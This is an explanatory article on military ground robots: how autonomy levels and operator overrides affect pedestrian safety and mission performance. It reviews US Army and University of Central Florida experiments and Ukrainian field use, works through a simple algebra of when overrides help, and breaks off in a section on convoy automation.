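# Human safety, mission performance and levels of autonomy in military robots

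## Who can be hurt by a military robot, and how are autonomy and safety measured?

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to haul supplies, scout, clear mines or fire weapons without a person aboard. Those that work on land are called unmanned ground vehicles. An operator drives them remotely or lets their software do some or all of the driving. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists weight classes for them from under 8 pounds (3.6 kg) to over 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes).

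Suppose one of the heavier vehicles is driving down a city street and a person steps off the kerb in front of it. In a car, the driver would have to notice the person, work out whether they are going to cross, and choose between braking, steering round them and carrying on. With a military robot, these tasks may fall to an operator watching video several kilometres away, to software on the vehicle, or to a mixture of the two. How an army divides them affects both whether the person gets hurt and how quickly the vehicle finishes its route. These two outcomes are measured separately.

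### Present use

Ground robots were rare in combat until recently. Ukraine went from one-off battlefield experiments to thousands of vehicles in two years, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. These robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*), and almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot unit. Their use grew because small Russian attack drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, have made roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles.

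*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

Russia also uses ground robots, but the numbers are unreliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the claim in its title alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. Both figures come from Ukraine, and they cannot both be right unless they count different things.

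The US Army is at an earlier stage. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes how the Army tested autonomous trucks and robotic equipment for breaching, or opening a path through obstacles, at Fort Bragg in August 2026. In October the Army announced a new command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include combat vehicles, breaching and reconnaissance.

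### The people at risk

Human safety means freedom from unintended injury for anyone near the system. This includes a farmer whom an armed robot accidentally runs over, but not an enemy soldier whom it shoots on purpose.

Armies buy ground robots largely to protect the soldiers whose work the robots take over. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko considers losing six robots justified, because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same drone-covered ground. Robots can protect soldiers only as long as the supply of robots lasts. Vivdych reports that, according to Ukraine, losses of ground robots are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs.

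An operator at a screen is usually safer than a driver in a cab, but somebody still has to load the robot, repair it and free it when it gets stuck. A photograph from 12 November 2026 in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* shows soldiers helping a ground robot that had driven onto sand beside a road in Donetsk region. Crews may also share a convoy with robots. NIST uses the term "robotic follower" for a computer-controlled vehicle that retraces the route of a vehicle ahead. A follower that brakes late endangers anyone riding in the vehicle ahead.

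Troops on foot have no armour to protect them from the robot, and in a fight they are watching for the enemy. They can at least train with the robot and learn how it behaves, but civilians get no such training and may not realise that the vehicle has no driver. NIST classes pedestrians as "bystanders", people who share the robot's surroundings without a known role in its work, and notes that bystander and vehicle must each be able to predict, to some degree, what the other will do. The only protection required in that entry is for the vehicle, which should be able to guard itself against a hostile bystander.

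Large vehicles pose an extra hazard to pedestrians. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 54 participants crossed a multi-lane road without traffic signals. A driverless truck has limited braking, gives pedestrians few of the cues that a driver would, and hides the traffic beyond it. Someone who crosses safely in front of the truck can therefore walk into the path of a second vehicle in the far lane. The experiment's trucks were civilian, but a military vehicle of similar size would block the view in the same way.

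A robot can make one of these groups safer and another less safe during the same mission. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle, and sent a robot about 12 km each way to collect a wounded soldier. The trip took 12 hours, and a drone hit the robot along the way. The soldier survived and no rescue crew had to make the journey, but the soldier rode with nobody alongside to help. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a fictional scene with the same dilemma, in which soldiers watch uneasily as a robot drives off with an unconscious comrade, knowing that an ordinary evacuation would put more of them in danger.

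Using a driverless vehicle for a supply run through a town involves a similar trade-off. It keeps a driver out of danger but puts a heavy vehicle on the street that could injure residents. An army that counted only its own casualties would see the benefit and miss any harm to residents.

### Levels of autonomy

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine does and decides without a person. Teleoperation is at the low end. The operator directly controls the vehicle from a distance, usually through its cameras. If a person steps into the street, the operator has to see them on the screen and brake. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers a little over 8 metres a second, so with a half-second video delay it travels about 4 metres before the operator can see that anyone has moved. Teleoperation is still in use. UNITED24 Media describes the platforms now taking over Ukrainian deliveries and evacuations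 as remotely operated.

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve or change it. A pedestrian's safety depends on what the vehicle does during that wait. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews an experiment in which the software always stopped the robot before suggesting a course of action. If the robot needed approval before braking, the operator's reaction time would delay the stop.

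Under management by exception, the machine instead acts on its own choice unless the operator overrides it with a different decision. The vehicle stops for the pedestrian, or fails to, without the operator's approval. A bad choice stands if the operator is busy with something else and not looking at the right screen.

With full autonomy, no person takes part in the decision. NIST defines a fully autonomous system as one that accomplishes its mission without human intervention, but only "within a defined scope". A vehicle could therefore meet that definition on a fenced test track and still be unfit for a market street.

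Researchers also rate these arrangements on numbered scales, but they do not all use the same one. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses a ten-level scale that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), written for Canada's defence research agency, uses another, which Endsley and Kaber published in 1999.

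| Level | Parasuraman scale, from Chen and colleagues | Endsley–Kaber scale, from Bray-Miners and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person makes all decisions and takes all actions | Person performs all tasks |
| 2 | Computer offers a complete set of alternatives | System helps to perform the action the person selected |
| 3 | Computer narrows the choice to a few | Person generates and selects options; system carries them out |
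| 4 | Computer suggests one alternative | Both generate options; person selects; both carry out |
| 5 | Computer executes its suggestion if the person approves | System lists options; person picks from these or adds others; system carries out |
| 6 | Person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | System selects an option and carries it out if the person consents |
| 7 | Computer acts, then informs the person as necessary | Person must choose from the system's list; system carries out |
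| 8 | Computer acts and informs the person only on request | System selects and carries out; person may add options |
| 9 | Computer acts and determines whether to inform the person | System does everything; person supervises and can intervene |
| 10 | Computer makes all decisions and acts without regard to the person | System does everything; person has no part |

On the Parasuraman scale, Chen and colleagues place management by consent at roughly levels 3 to 5 and management by exception at about level 6. On the Endsley–Kaber scale, level 6 is a form of management by consent, and level 9 is the closest to management by exception. A vehicle sold as "level 6" could therefore either wait for the operator's approval or act without it.

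NIST instead rates autonomy by the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and how much the robot and its operator have to interact. This approach suits anyone concerned about pedestrians, because driving unaided on a crowded street is much harder than driving unaided along an empty desert track. A high rating therefore reflects several factors, and the operator's share of control is only one of them.

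### Four stages that designers can automate separately

A single level also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. The Parasuraman scale is based on four stages of handling information: gathering it, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying out the action. For a vehicle on the street, these could be detecting a shape with a sensor, recognising it as a person about to cross, deciding to brake and applying the brakes.

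Designers can automate any of these stages and leave the rest to the operator. A teleoperated vehicle whose display draws a box around each pedestrian automates much of the gathering and analysing, but the operator still decides what to do. Adding an emergency brake would automate all four stages for one narrow purpose, though a person would still do the ordinary driving. In one of the Army's pedestrian experiments, the software detected objects and stopped the robot, the operator identified what it had found, and the software then chose the response according to the rules of engagement, the orders that state what soldiers may do in which circumstances.

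This breakdown is more informative for safety than the overall level, because a failure at any stage can injure someone. For example, a robot with perfect brakes can still hit a child if its software mistakes the child for a litter bin.

### Measuring the operator

Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which the operator rates the task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The ratings give an overall score and show which kind of demand contributed most. They need a baseline for comparison, which was driving to work in one study that Bray-Miners and colleagues summarise. Other experimenters set the workload themselves, by adding radio chatter or harmless targets to a scene, and measure the effect on performance. They then know how hard they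 made the task, but the operator may have found it harder or easier than they intended.

Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness has three layers, which are perceiving what is around, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might see a person at the kerb, understand that the person is facing the road, and foresee that they will be in front of the vehicle in two seconds. To test this, experimenters pause a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask questions such as where the nearest pedestrian was and which way they were heading. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Endsley and Kaber used this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, with 30 participants in 1999. It scores answers as right or wrong instead of relying on opinion, but it interrupts the task and suits a simulator far better than a moving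 vehicle. The score also depends on which questions are asked, because an operator who can give the robot's position and fuel state may score well without knowing that someone is standing beside it.

Trust is usually a matter of questionnaires too: operators rate how far they would rely on the system. A high rating is good news only if the machine deserves it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with reliability, the share of the machine's decisions or detections that are correct. Chen and colleagues give the rule for a well-calibrated operator as an inequality:

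*Intervene if P(operator's decision is correct) > P(machine's decision is correct).*

If the software is right nine times in ten and the operator is right seven times in ten on the same video, the operator should override the software only when there is a specific reason to think it is wrong, such as a pedestrian in plain view whom it has not marked. Researchers cannot learn from a questionnaire after the session whether the operator told these cases apart. They have to compare each override with what the software would have done.

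### Measuring the mission and the danger

Mission performance is how well the assigned task gets done. It can be measured by the time taken, the share of the route completed or the number of targets found. In a 2002 simulation of unmanned aircraft reviewed by Chen and colleagues, Ruff and colleagues defined mission efficiency as the number of targets destroyed divided by the number of missiles fired. Their measure of "survivability" counted hits on the aircraft. Such terms can suggest that a study covered human safety when it recorded only the survival of equipment.

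Ukraine's monthly totals are mission measures too. Farrell explains that units log each successful robot mission in the army's Delta software and earn points to spend on equipment. The totals show how much work the robots do, but not how many soldiers they saved or whether they hurt anyone during a mission.

Human safety needs to be measured separately from mission performance. Collisions with people are the most direct evidence, but they are rare, and researchers cannot stage them with live pedestrians. Near misses are more common, and researchers can count them if they define beforehand how near is too near, for example by distance or by the seconds left before impact. In a simulation, they can also score whether the robot responded correctly in every encounter. The robot may fail to report a person who is there, or it may raise a false alarm and stop when nobody is there. Missing a person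 can kill them, while a false alarm mostly delays the mission and so lowers the mission score. However, a vehicle that halts under fire for no reason also endangers anyone travelling with it.

The Army's pedestrian experiments relied on correct responses because these are easy to collect in quantity. The experimenters used the rules of engagement to define which responses were correct, and in some scenes the correct response was to keep going because intelligence indicated danger. A high score therefore showed that the robot and operator had followed their orders, which is good evidence of pedestrian safety only to the extent that the orders protected pedestrians.

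### The Army's safe-operations programme

In 2000 the US Congress called for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, as Bray-Miners and colleagues recount. That many unmanned vehicles would have had to work close to soldiers and, in cities, to civilians. From about 2008 to 2013 the US Army funded research on this problem through a programme called Safe Operations for Unmanned Reconnaissance in Complex Environments (SOURCE). According to Barnes and colleagues, the programme's human-robot research aimed to understand how autonomy and new interfaces affect the safety of people in the same area as the robots, and how autonomy affects the mission.

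The programme considered the safety of both the people using the robots and the people in the robots' way. At Fort Leonard Wood, nine participants tried a bomb-disposal robot with a three-dimensional display and a controller that passed the feel of the robot's arm back to the hand. The aim was to keep soldiers away from the bomb. Teams at Fort Benning tested voice control and displays that gave soldiers the sense of being where the robot was, partly to free their eyes and hands. In Orlando, Army researchers built RoboLeader, a software agent that helped one operator re-route up to eight robots. All of this work could protect the robots' users. The group at the University of Central Florida varied a robot's level of autonomy as it drove through city streets and scored how it responded to people in its way.

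## Does more autonomy make a robot safer for pedestrians?

In the University of Central Florida's experiments, a robot that stopped automatically reacted correctly far more often than one an operator controlled manually. But more autonomy was not better for every part of the job. Results improved when the operator identified what the robot had stopped for. Operators could also make up for software that was often wrong, but they spoiled some of its good decisions, especially when they had to approve every decision.

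Florian Jentsch's group ran two experiments on this question. The main public account of both is the 2013 review by Barnes and colleagues, which covers them in about two pages and gives no sample sizes. The Army received a presentation on the first experiment in August 2011 (Keebler, Jentsch and colleagues, *Safe Operation of Autonomous Robot Teams*) and a report on the second in 2012.

### Detection and stopping in a model city

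In the first experiment, participants worked with model robotic vehicles in a 1/35-scale Iraqi city, where an adult would be about 5 cm tall. The researchers split each encounter into three tasks: detecting a possibly significant object and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing an action under the rules of engagement. They wrote those rules and gave them to participants before each session.

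| | Manual | Shared | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and stop | Operator | Software | Software |
| Identify the object | Operator | Operator | Software, unless the operator overrode it |
| Choose the action | Operator | Software | Software, unless the operator overrode it |
| Correct detection and stopping | 37% | 58% | 67% |

Operators with manual control got detection and stopping wrong in nearly two-thirds of cases. Barnes and colleagues conclude that manual operators struggle to notice surprises and respond to them, and that automation is safer for this task even when it makes mistakes. The comparison supports this conclusion only in relative terms, because software that gets a third of these cases wrong would still be dangerous on a street full of people.

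The percentages also cover more than pedestrians, because the robot had to stop for any object that might matter. Each is a single accuracy figure that combines missed objects with unnecessary stops, although missed objects are the greater danger to pedestrians.

The gap between 58 and 67 percent is odd because software did the detecting and stopping in both conditions. Barnes and colleagues offer no explanation. The gap may be chance. If every encounter counted as an independent trial, a nine-point gap would have needed about 220 encounters per condition to pass the usual test of statistical significance, while the 21-point gap between manual and shared control would have needed a little over 40. Or the operator's later actions may somehow have affected the score for stopping. Without the full data, the safest reading is that automatic stopping beat manual stopping in both conditions. The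 nine-point gap is weak evidence that sharing control made detection worse.

For the other two tasks, shared control did better than either manual control or autonomy, except when the operator's workload was high. The software detects an object and the operator identifies it, a contribution the researchers called "perception by proxy". For example, a robot might stop for a shape at the roadside and leave the operator to decide whether it is a crouching child or a sack of rubbish.

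In the experiment, it was best to let the software choose the action. This is not very surprising, because the rules were written in advance and, once somebody had identified the object, the remaining job was mostly to apply the right one. Soldiers in a real town may face cases that the rules do not cover, and the experiment gives little evidence of how software would handle them.

The workload exception also matters because a robot that relies on its operator to identify people loses the benefit of shared control when the operator is busiest. In combat, that may be when the street is most dangerous.

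### Consent, exception and full autonomy

Operators in the autonomy condition could override the software's identification and its choice of action, and the results suggested that these overrides sometimes did more harm than good. The researchers therefore designed a second experiment to study overrides. They ran it in a computer simulation, the Mixed Initiative Experimental (MIX) environment, which gave them closer control over the robot's speed and the pedestrians' crossings.

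Participants knew that pedestrians would cross the robot's path. Each scene had a cover story and rules of engagement, which together determined the correct response. The researchers compared three ways of choosing a response: full autonomy, management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the software always stopped the robot before suggesting a response.

They also varied how often the software chose correctly, setting it at 60 percent in some scenes and 90 percent in others.

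Management by exception produced significantly more correct responses overall than full autonomy or management by consent. With the 90 percent software, it did almost as well as full autonomy. With the 60 percent software, it did better than full autonomy because operators replaced some of the bad choices. Management by consent produced the fewest correct responses overall, although operators trusted it more than full autonomy.

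Barnes and colleagues attribute the poor result for consent to operators second-guessing the software. Operators were more inclined to change a suggestion when it was right, and highly reliable software usually made the right suggestion.

The structure of the task makes this plausible. Over 100 encounters with the 90 percent software, an operator working by consent must accept or reject 90 correct suggestions, and could wrongly reject any of them. Under management by exception, those 90 choices stand if the operator does nothing, and the operator might step in only when something looks clearly wrong. Being asked for approval may also make people think the suggestion needs correcting, though the published results do not test this.

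If the operator does nothing, the software's mistakes also go uncorrected. Participants in the experiment had been warned about pedestrians, but a vehicle commander who is talking on the radio and looking for the enemy would probably catch fewer errors. The advantage of management by exception over full autonomy could therefore shrink or disappear in the field.

### What the experiment counted as safe

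In the second experiment, the rules of engagement defined the correct response, so the "safe" choice was sometimes to drive on. Barnes and colleagues still present the score as a measure of civilian safety.

Wrongly telling the robot to wait lowers the score as much as wrongly sending it forward, which complicates the case against management by consent. The robot always stopped before asking for approval, and a stationary robot cannot run anyone over. If the operator then told it to wait when the software had correctly suggested driving on, the pedestrian would be no worse off, though soldiers travelling with the robot might be if the stop left them exposed. If the operator sent the robot forward when it should have waited, the pedestrian could be hurt.

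The review does not report collision counts or how many errors were of each kind, so the experiment is weak evidence about which arrangement would injure the fewest pedestrians.

### When does an override help?

Some simple algebra explains how an override can improve one system and damage another. It needs three quantities:

- *r* is the software's reliability, or the share of its decisions that are correct.
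- *h* is the chance that the operator corrects a decision that was wrong.
- *w* is the chance that the operator spoils a decision that was right.

The software is right with probability *r*, and the operator leaves that decision intact with probability 1 − *w*. This gives *r*(1 − *w*) correct decisions. The software is wrong with probability 1 − *r*, and the operator puts it right with probability *h*, which adds (1 − *r*)*h*. Together:

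*Share of correct decisions = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)h*

Suppose an operator corrects half of the software's mistakes (*h* = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of its good decisions (*w* = 0.1). If the software is right 90 percent of the time, then over 100 encounters the operator spoils 9 of its 90 good decisions and corrects 5 of its 10 bad ones. That leaves 86 correct decisions, fewer than the 90 the software would have made alone. If the software is right only 60 percent of the time, the same operator spoils 6 good decisions and corrects 20 bad ones, which raises the total from 60 to 74.

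The operator is equally skilled in both cases. What changes is the number of mistakes available to correct and the number of good decisions available to spoil. An override raises the share of correct decisions only if

*(1 − r)h > rw, or equivalently h/w > r/(1 − r).*

For the hypothetical operator, the break-even reliability is about 83 percent. As the table shows, the condition becomes harder to meet as software improves.

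| Software reliability | *h* must exceed *w* by a factor of | Highest tolerable *w* if *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

When software is 99 percent reliable, an operator who catches half of its mistakes still makes the system less accurate if they also wrongly override more than about one in 200 of its correct decisions. Supervisors therefore need to be much more restrained about overriding software as it becomes more reliable.

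The formula can also reproduce the ranking of the three arrangements if operators correct half of the mistakes under both consent and exception, but spoil 20 percent of good decisions under consent and only 6 percent under exception. These rates are also invented, and the averages assume equal numbers of encounters at each reliability.

| | 90% software | 60% software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
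| Full autonomy | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Management by exception | 89.6% | 76.4% | 83% |
| Management by consent | 77% | 68% | 72.5% |

As in the experiment, exception ranks first overall and consent last, and exception does only slightly worse than highly reliable autonomy but much better than unreliable autonomy. A difference in how often operators spoil good decisions could therefore produce this pattern by itself, even if they are equally good at catching bad ones. This may not be what happened, because operators may have differed on both counts, and the review does not report the two rates.

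Two assumptions limit how far an army could rely on this calculation. The first is that *h* and *w* stay fixed, when both probably depend on the scene, the operator's workload and the time available to decide. The second is that software and operators fail independently. They may instead fail on the same cases, such as when smoke hides a person from both. An operator with a respectable average *h* could therefore be of little help in the encounters that matter most.

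The other assumption is that all mistakes are equally bad. In the earlier example, the operator corrected 5 mistakes but made 9 new ones, reducing the number of correct decisions from 90 to 86. If all 5 corrected mistakes would have sent the robot into a pedestrian, and all 9 new ones only caused unnecessary stops, most people would want the override despite the lower score. With these numbers, the override is worthwhile if the average corrected mistake would have done more than 1.8 times (9 divided by 5) as much harm as the average new one. An injury is far worse than a short delay on a quiet street, though the comparison is closer when a stop leaves soldiers under fire.

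This suggests treating the two kinds of override differently. Letting the operator stop the robot at any time adds little risk for pedestrians, because a mistaken stop usually just causes delay. Letting the operator cancel an automatic stop is much riskier, and a designer could reasonably require a second confirmation for it. The Florida experiments did not test such a rule.

### Can designers make overrides more accurate?

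No published study appears to have replicated either pedestrian experiment, with the software of 2011 and 2012 or with anything newer. Age matters more for the first experiment, because its 67 percent figure is a poor guide to what a current robot can detect. The second is less dated, because the researchers set the software's reliability themselves and studied how people responded to it.

Later Army research has instead looked at how to help operators tell good decisions from bad ones. *Designing For Mixed-Initiative Interactions Between Human And Autonomous Systems In Complex Environments* (Barnes, Chen and Jentsch, 2016) concluded that shared decision-making depends on interfaces that show the software's reasoning. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reviews several experiments on this. It calls relying on unreliable automation "misuse" and failing to rely on reliable automation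 "disuse". In the formula, reducing misuse raises *h* and reducing disuse lowers *w*.

Mercado and colleagues ran one of these experiments in 2016, using a simulated base-defence mission with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, the software offered two plans and marked the one it preferred. The preferred plan was the better choice 63 percent of the time. Participants saw either the plans alone, the plans with the software's reasoning, or the plans with both the reasoning and the predicted outcome. Misuse and disuse both fell when participants saw more than the plans alone, and the extra information neither slowed participants nor raised their workload.

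That is encouraging, because a designer could reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. Telling operators to be more sceptical, for example, would probably make them catch more mistakes but also spoil more good decisions. However, the software in the experiment was right only 63 percent of the time, so operators had plenty of mistakes to correct. The experiment does not show whether the same display would keep operators from interfering with software that is right 99 percent of the time.

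In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, participants also saw how uncertain the software was. Their decisions improved, most clearly when they needed to reject its suggestion. Two experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad found no clear benefit from showing uncertainty, so the effect may depend on the task or the display.

Giving operators more information can also make them perform worse. In a simulated convoy, operators supervised an unmanned ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle. Software suggested route changes when something unexpected happened. Short written explanations reduced misuse, but superfluous information worsened performance.

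None of these experiments involved a pedestrian stepping into the road. Operators choosing between plans or routes have time to read an explanation, but an operator watching a moving robot may not. An automatic stop could give the operator time to look at the object and read the software's reasoning on the screen. This would combine the automatic detection of the first Florida experiment with the better displays that came later, but the combination would still need to be tested.

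### Evidence from other kinds of shared control

Experiments on other tasks also give some support to mixing human and machine control. Barnes and colleagues describe one of the Army's RoboLeader simulations, in which four robots had to trap a moving vehicle. Full automation found a correct solution 86 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when the operator chose the robots' end points and the software worked out the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that sharing the task helped.

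Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin studied remotely operated robots in two experiments modelled on disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot. Systems that let the operator switch autonomy levels during the task navigated better than systems fixed in a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. This matters for pedestrians because the best level may change along a route. An operator might let the robot drive itself on an empty road and take closer control in a market. However, a robot can navigate well and still come too close to people, and the operator could switch at the wrong moment.

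Research on full-size military vehicles has focused on other questions. At Fort Carson in 2020, the US Army tested crews operating armed robotic vehicles alongside a crewed one in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues assessed the crews' performance and the trust within their teams in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Their findings cannot show whether the Florida results would hold on a real street.

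### Decisions that cannot wait for a person

Some decisions leave an operator no time to approve or override them. In their 2017 review, Barnes and colleagues argue that software should be able to avoid a collision without waiting for permission. They also want people to be able to take back control in an emergency, for example to stop a robot from attacking its own side.

Authority can also pass from the operator to the software as time runs out. One example is a missile defence system in which the operator can override the software until a critical moment, after which the system acts automatically. A ground robot could follow a similar rule. If it detected a person well ahead, it could slow down and ask the operator what to do. If nobody answered in time, it would stop.

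Under management by exception, a robot that wrongly chooses to drive on will do so if the operator is too busy to override it. With this rule, it would stop instead. The rule would also leave the operator free to work out what the robot had found, which people did well in the model city. It would still protect pedestrians only if the robot detected them, since otherwise the robot would neither slow down nor ask for help.

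## Does autonomy lighten the operator's workload and improve awareness?

Autonomy usually lightens the operator's workload, as long as the software works properly. In the most detailed Army experiment on the subject, operators with software assistance found their task less demanding and spotted more armed threats. Their situation awareness scores also rose, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

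A lighter workload helps the people near a vehicle only if the operator uses the spare attention to watch them. The operator might use it for the radio instead, or the army might give the operator another robot to control. Most of the experiments measured the operator's effort and success at finding targets, and few recorded anything about bystanders.

### A software agent that manages the robots

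Controlling several robots one at a time takes effort, because at each switch the operator must first work out what the next robot has been doing. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research in which operators with more robots responded more slowly, were less aware of their surroundings and had more accidents.

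The US Army Research Laboratory developed RoboLeader to reduce this burden. The robots can avoid obstacles and drive to a set point by themselves. RoboLeader collects information from them, works out a plan and sends each its route, so the operator deals with one agent instead of every robot. Barnes and colleagues liken it to a subordinate crew member who keeps track of the robots while the operator does other work.

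Wright and colleagues tested how much of a convoy commander's work to automate. Thirty people from the Orlando area, with an average age of 25, each commanded a crewed vehicle traveling through a simulated city with an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. They had to keep the three vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when a fire, roadblock or intelligence report required it. Meanwhile, they watched 360-degree camera views around the crewed vehicle and marked any armed person or vehicle.

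After about an hour of training, each participant completed three missions, one at each level of assistance. The researchers varied which level came first, so that practice would not favour any of them.

| | Manual | Partial assistance | Fuller assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping vehicles apart | Operator | Software | Software |
| Changing the route | Operator | Operator | Software proposes; operator approves or changes |
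| Watching for threats | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Targets detected | 55% | 65% | 64% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| False reports of hostile targets | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |

Wright and colleagues call the last condition "fully autonomous", but the operator still approved every new route, so route planning was management by consent. The experiment did not test a convoy that chooses its own route through a city.

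Workload fell significantly at each step. About two-thirds of the drop came from automating the spacing, which operators otherwise managed by repeatedly pausing and restarting vehicles. Automating the route changes, which came up only several times per mission, saved less effort and did not help operators find more targets. A designer with a limited budget might therefore do better to automate a task that operators perform constantly than a decision they make occasionally.

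Eye tracking showed that participants put much of the effort the software saved them into watching the street. With software assistance, their eyes settled on about 15 percent more points, and they looked at the vehicles' camera views more often and for longer. However, the researchers had told them to look for targets, and they had little else to do, whereas a real commander would have more distractions.

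With assistance, participants missed about a third of the armed targets near their route, compared with nearly half without it. That is still a poor result for the crew's own protection.

The awareness result is harder to interpret. The simulation paused for a question five times per mission, so each answer was worth 20 points. Average scores rose by only 6 points from manual to fuller assistance, and the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.43). With 30 participants and so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. It is fair to conclude that assistance did not noticeably harm awareness while everything worked, but it may still have had an effect.

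### Civilians as visual noise

The simulated streets also contained friendly soldiers on foot and unarmed civilians, whom the researchers added to make the armed targets harder to pick out. The experiment's performance measures covered targets, false reports, awareness and workload, but not collisions, near misses or harm to these people.

False reports, in which a participant marked something harmless as hostile, were the closest thing to a measure of danger to bystanders. In the simulation, a false report only put an icon on a map, but on a real mission it could lead a soldier to shoot an unarmed person.

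These errors were rare. Each mission had several hundred potential distractors, and participants made an average of 2.43 false reports with manual control, 3.23 with partial assistance and 2.40 with fuller assistance. The overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). A direct comparison of partial and fuller assistance gave *p* = 0.047, but researchers normally rely on such pairwise tests only when the overall test is significant.

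The pattern still deserves a larger experiment. With partial assistance, participants made more correct reports and more false ones, as would happen if they had simply become more willing to report people. With fuller assistance, they found almost as many targets as with partial assistance and made no more false reports than with manual control. Counting only targets would slightly favor partial assistance, but if the difference in false reports is real, fuller assistance would be better for unarmed people.

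### Freeing convoy drivers to look around

Keeping a set distance from another vehicle is a large part of a convoy driver's job too. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues point out in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* that a civilian driver mainly has to make progress and avoid accidents, but a military driver must also watch for attack. They cite a crew study in which a person who drove while scanning the surroundings had a higher mental workload than one who only commanded the vehicle.

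In the late 2000s, the Army tried to relieve these drivers with a kit called Convoy Active Safety Technologies (CAST). A person drove the lead truck, which sent its data to the trucks behind, and the kit steered each follower. Soldiers in the followers' cabs watched for roadside bombs. Magnuson's *Robo-convoy* describes a control box with four buttons and a coloured light. Green meant high confidence that the trucks were in contact, amber meant caution, and red meant the driver had to take the wheel again.

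In an Army Research Laboratory experiment, soldiers looked for hidden bombs once while driving themselves and once while CAST drove. They spotted 25 percent more bombs, and from further away, when CAST drove, according to Jean in *Army, Marine Corps in pursuit of robotic convoy systems*. Jean's source was a director at Lockheed Martin, whose engineers worked on the programme. The director also said that there were no rear-end collisions. Collisions are a direct measure of crew safety, but this result means little without the distance driven or the number of collisions under manual driving.

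Burnett's *Robot-Assisted Convoys a Rolling Reality* describes a system in which a cable ran from the lead vehicle to the follower. A computer measured the cable's length and angle to find the leader's position, then steered and braked the follower to match. In another test, Army researchers tried to spot a simpler target, traffic cones along a course, first while driving and then while riding as passengers. They spotted the cones better as passengers, though Burnett gives no figures.

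In both accounts, the manual run came first. If the bombs or cones stayed in the same places, people may have done better the second time partly because they remembered where they were. Wright and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order. The convoy results still point in the same direction as those of the RoboLeader experiment, and steering a truck very likely interferes with searching a roadside. But the convoy tests are much weaker evidence of the benefit's size.

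Finding a bomb or a cone is also different from noticing a child about to run into the road, because the bomb stays still and the soldier has been told to look for it. A soldier who spends the drive searching the roadside for disturbed soil may be no quicker to notice a pedestrian, and the follower's software would have to brake for the pedestrian anyway.

Later programmes took the soldiers out of the following trucks. Defense One's *Marine Corps, Army take autonomous convoys for a spin* (2014) reports that the two services merged CAST with a Marine Corps project on unmanned cargo vehicles. In a later Army design, three soldiers in a lead vehicle would control nine unmanned cargo trucks. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes the three as a driver, a commander and a gunner. This design eliminates the risk to drivers in the nine trucks, but it also removes the people whom CAST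 had freed to look around. With even one soldier in each vehicle, the convoy would have ten people watching the road instead of three. Pedestrians near the ninth truck would depend almost entirely on its sensors for their safety.

The Army has since moved to end its own development of these trucks and look for commercial ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*.

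### Adding more vehicles can use up the saved effort

An army can also use autonomy to assign more vehicles to each operator. Each operator then gets more done but may be as busy as before.

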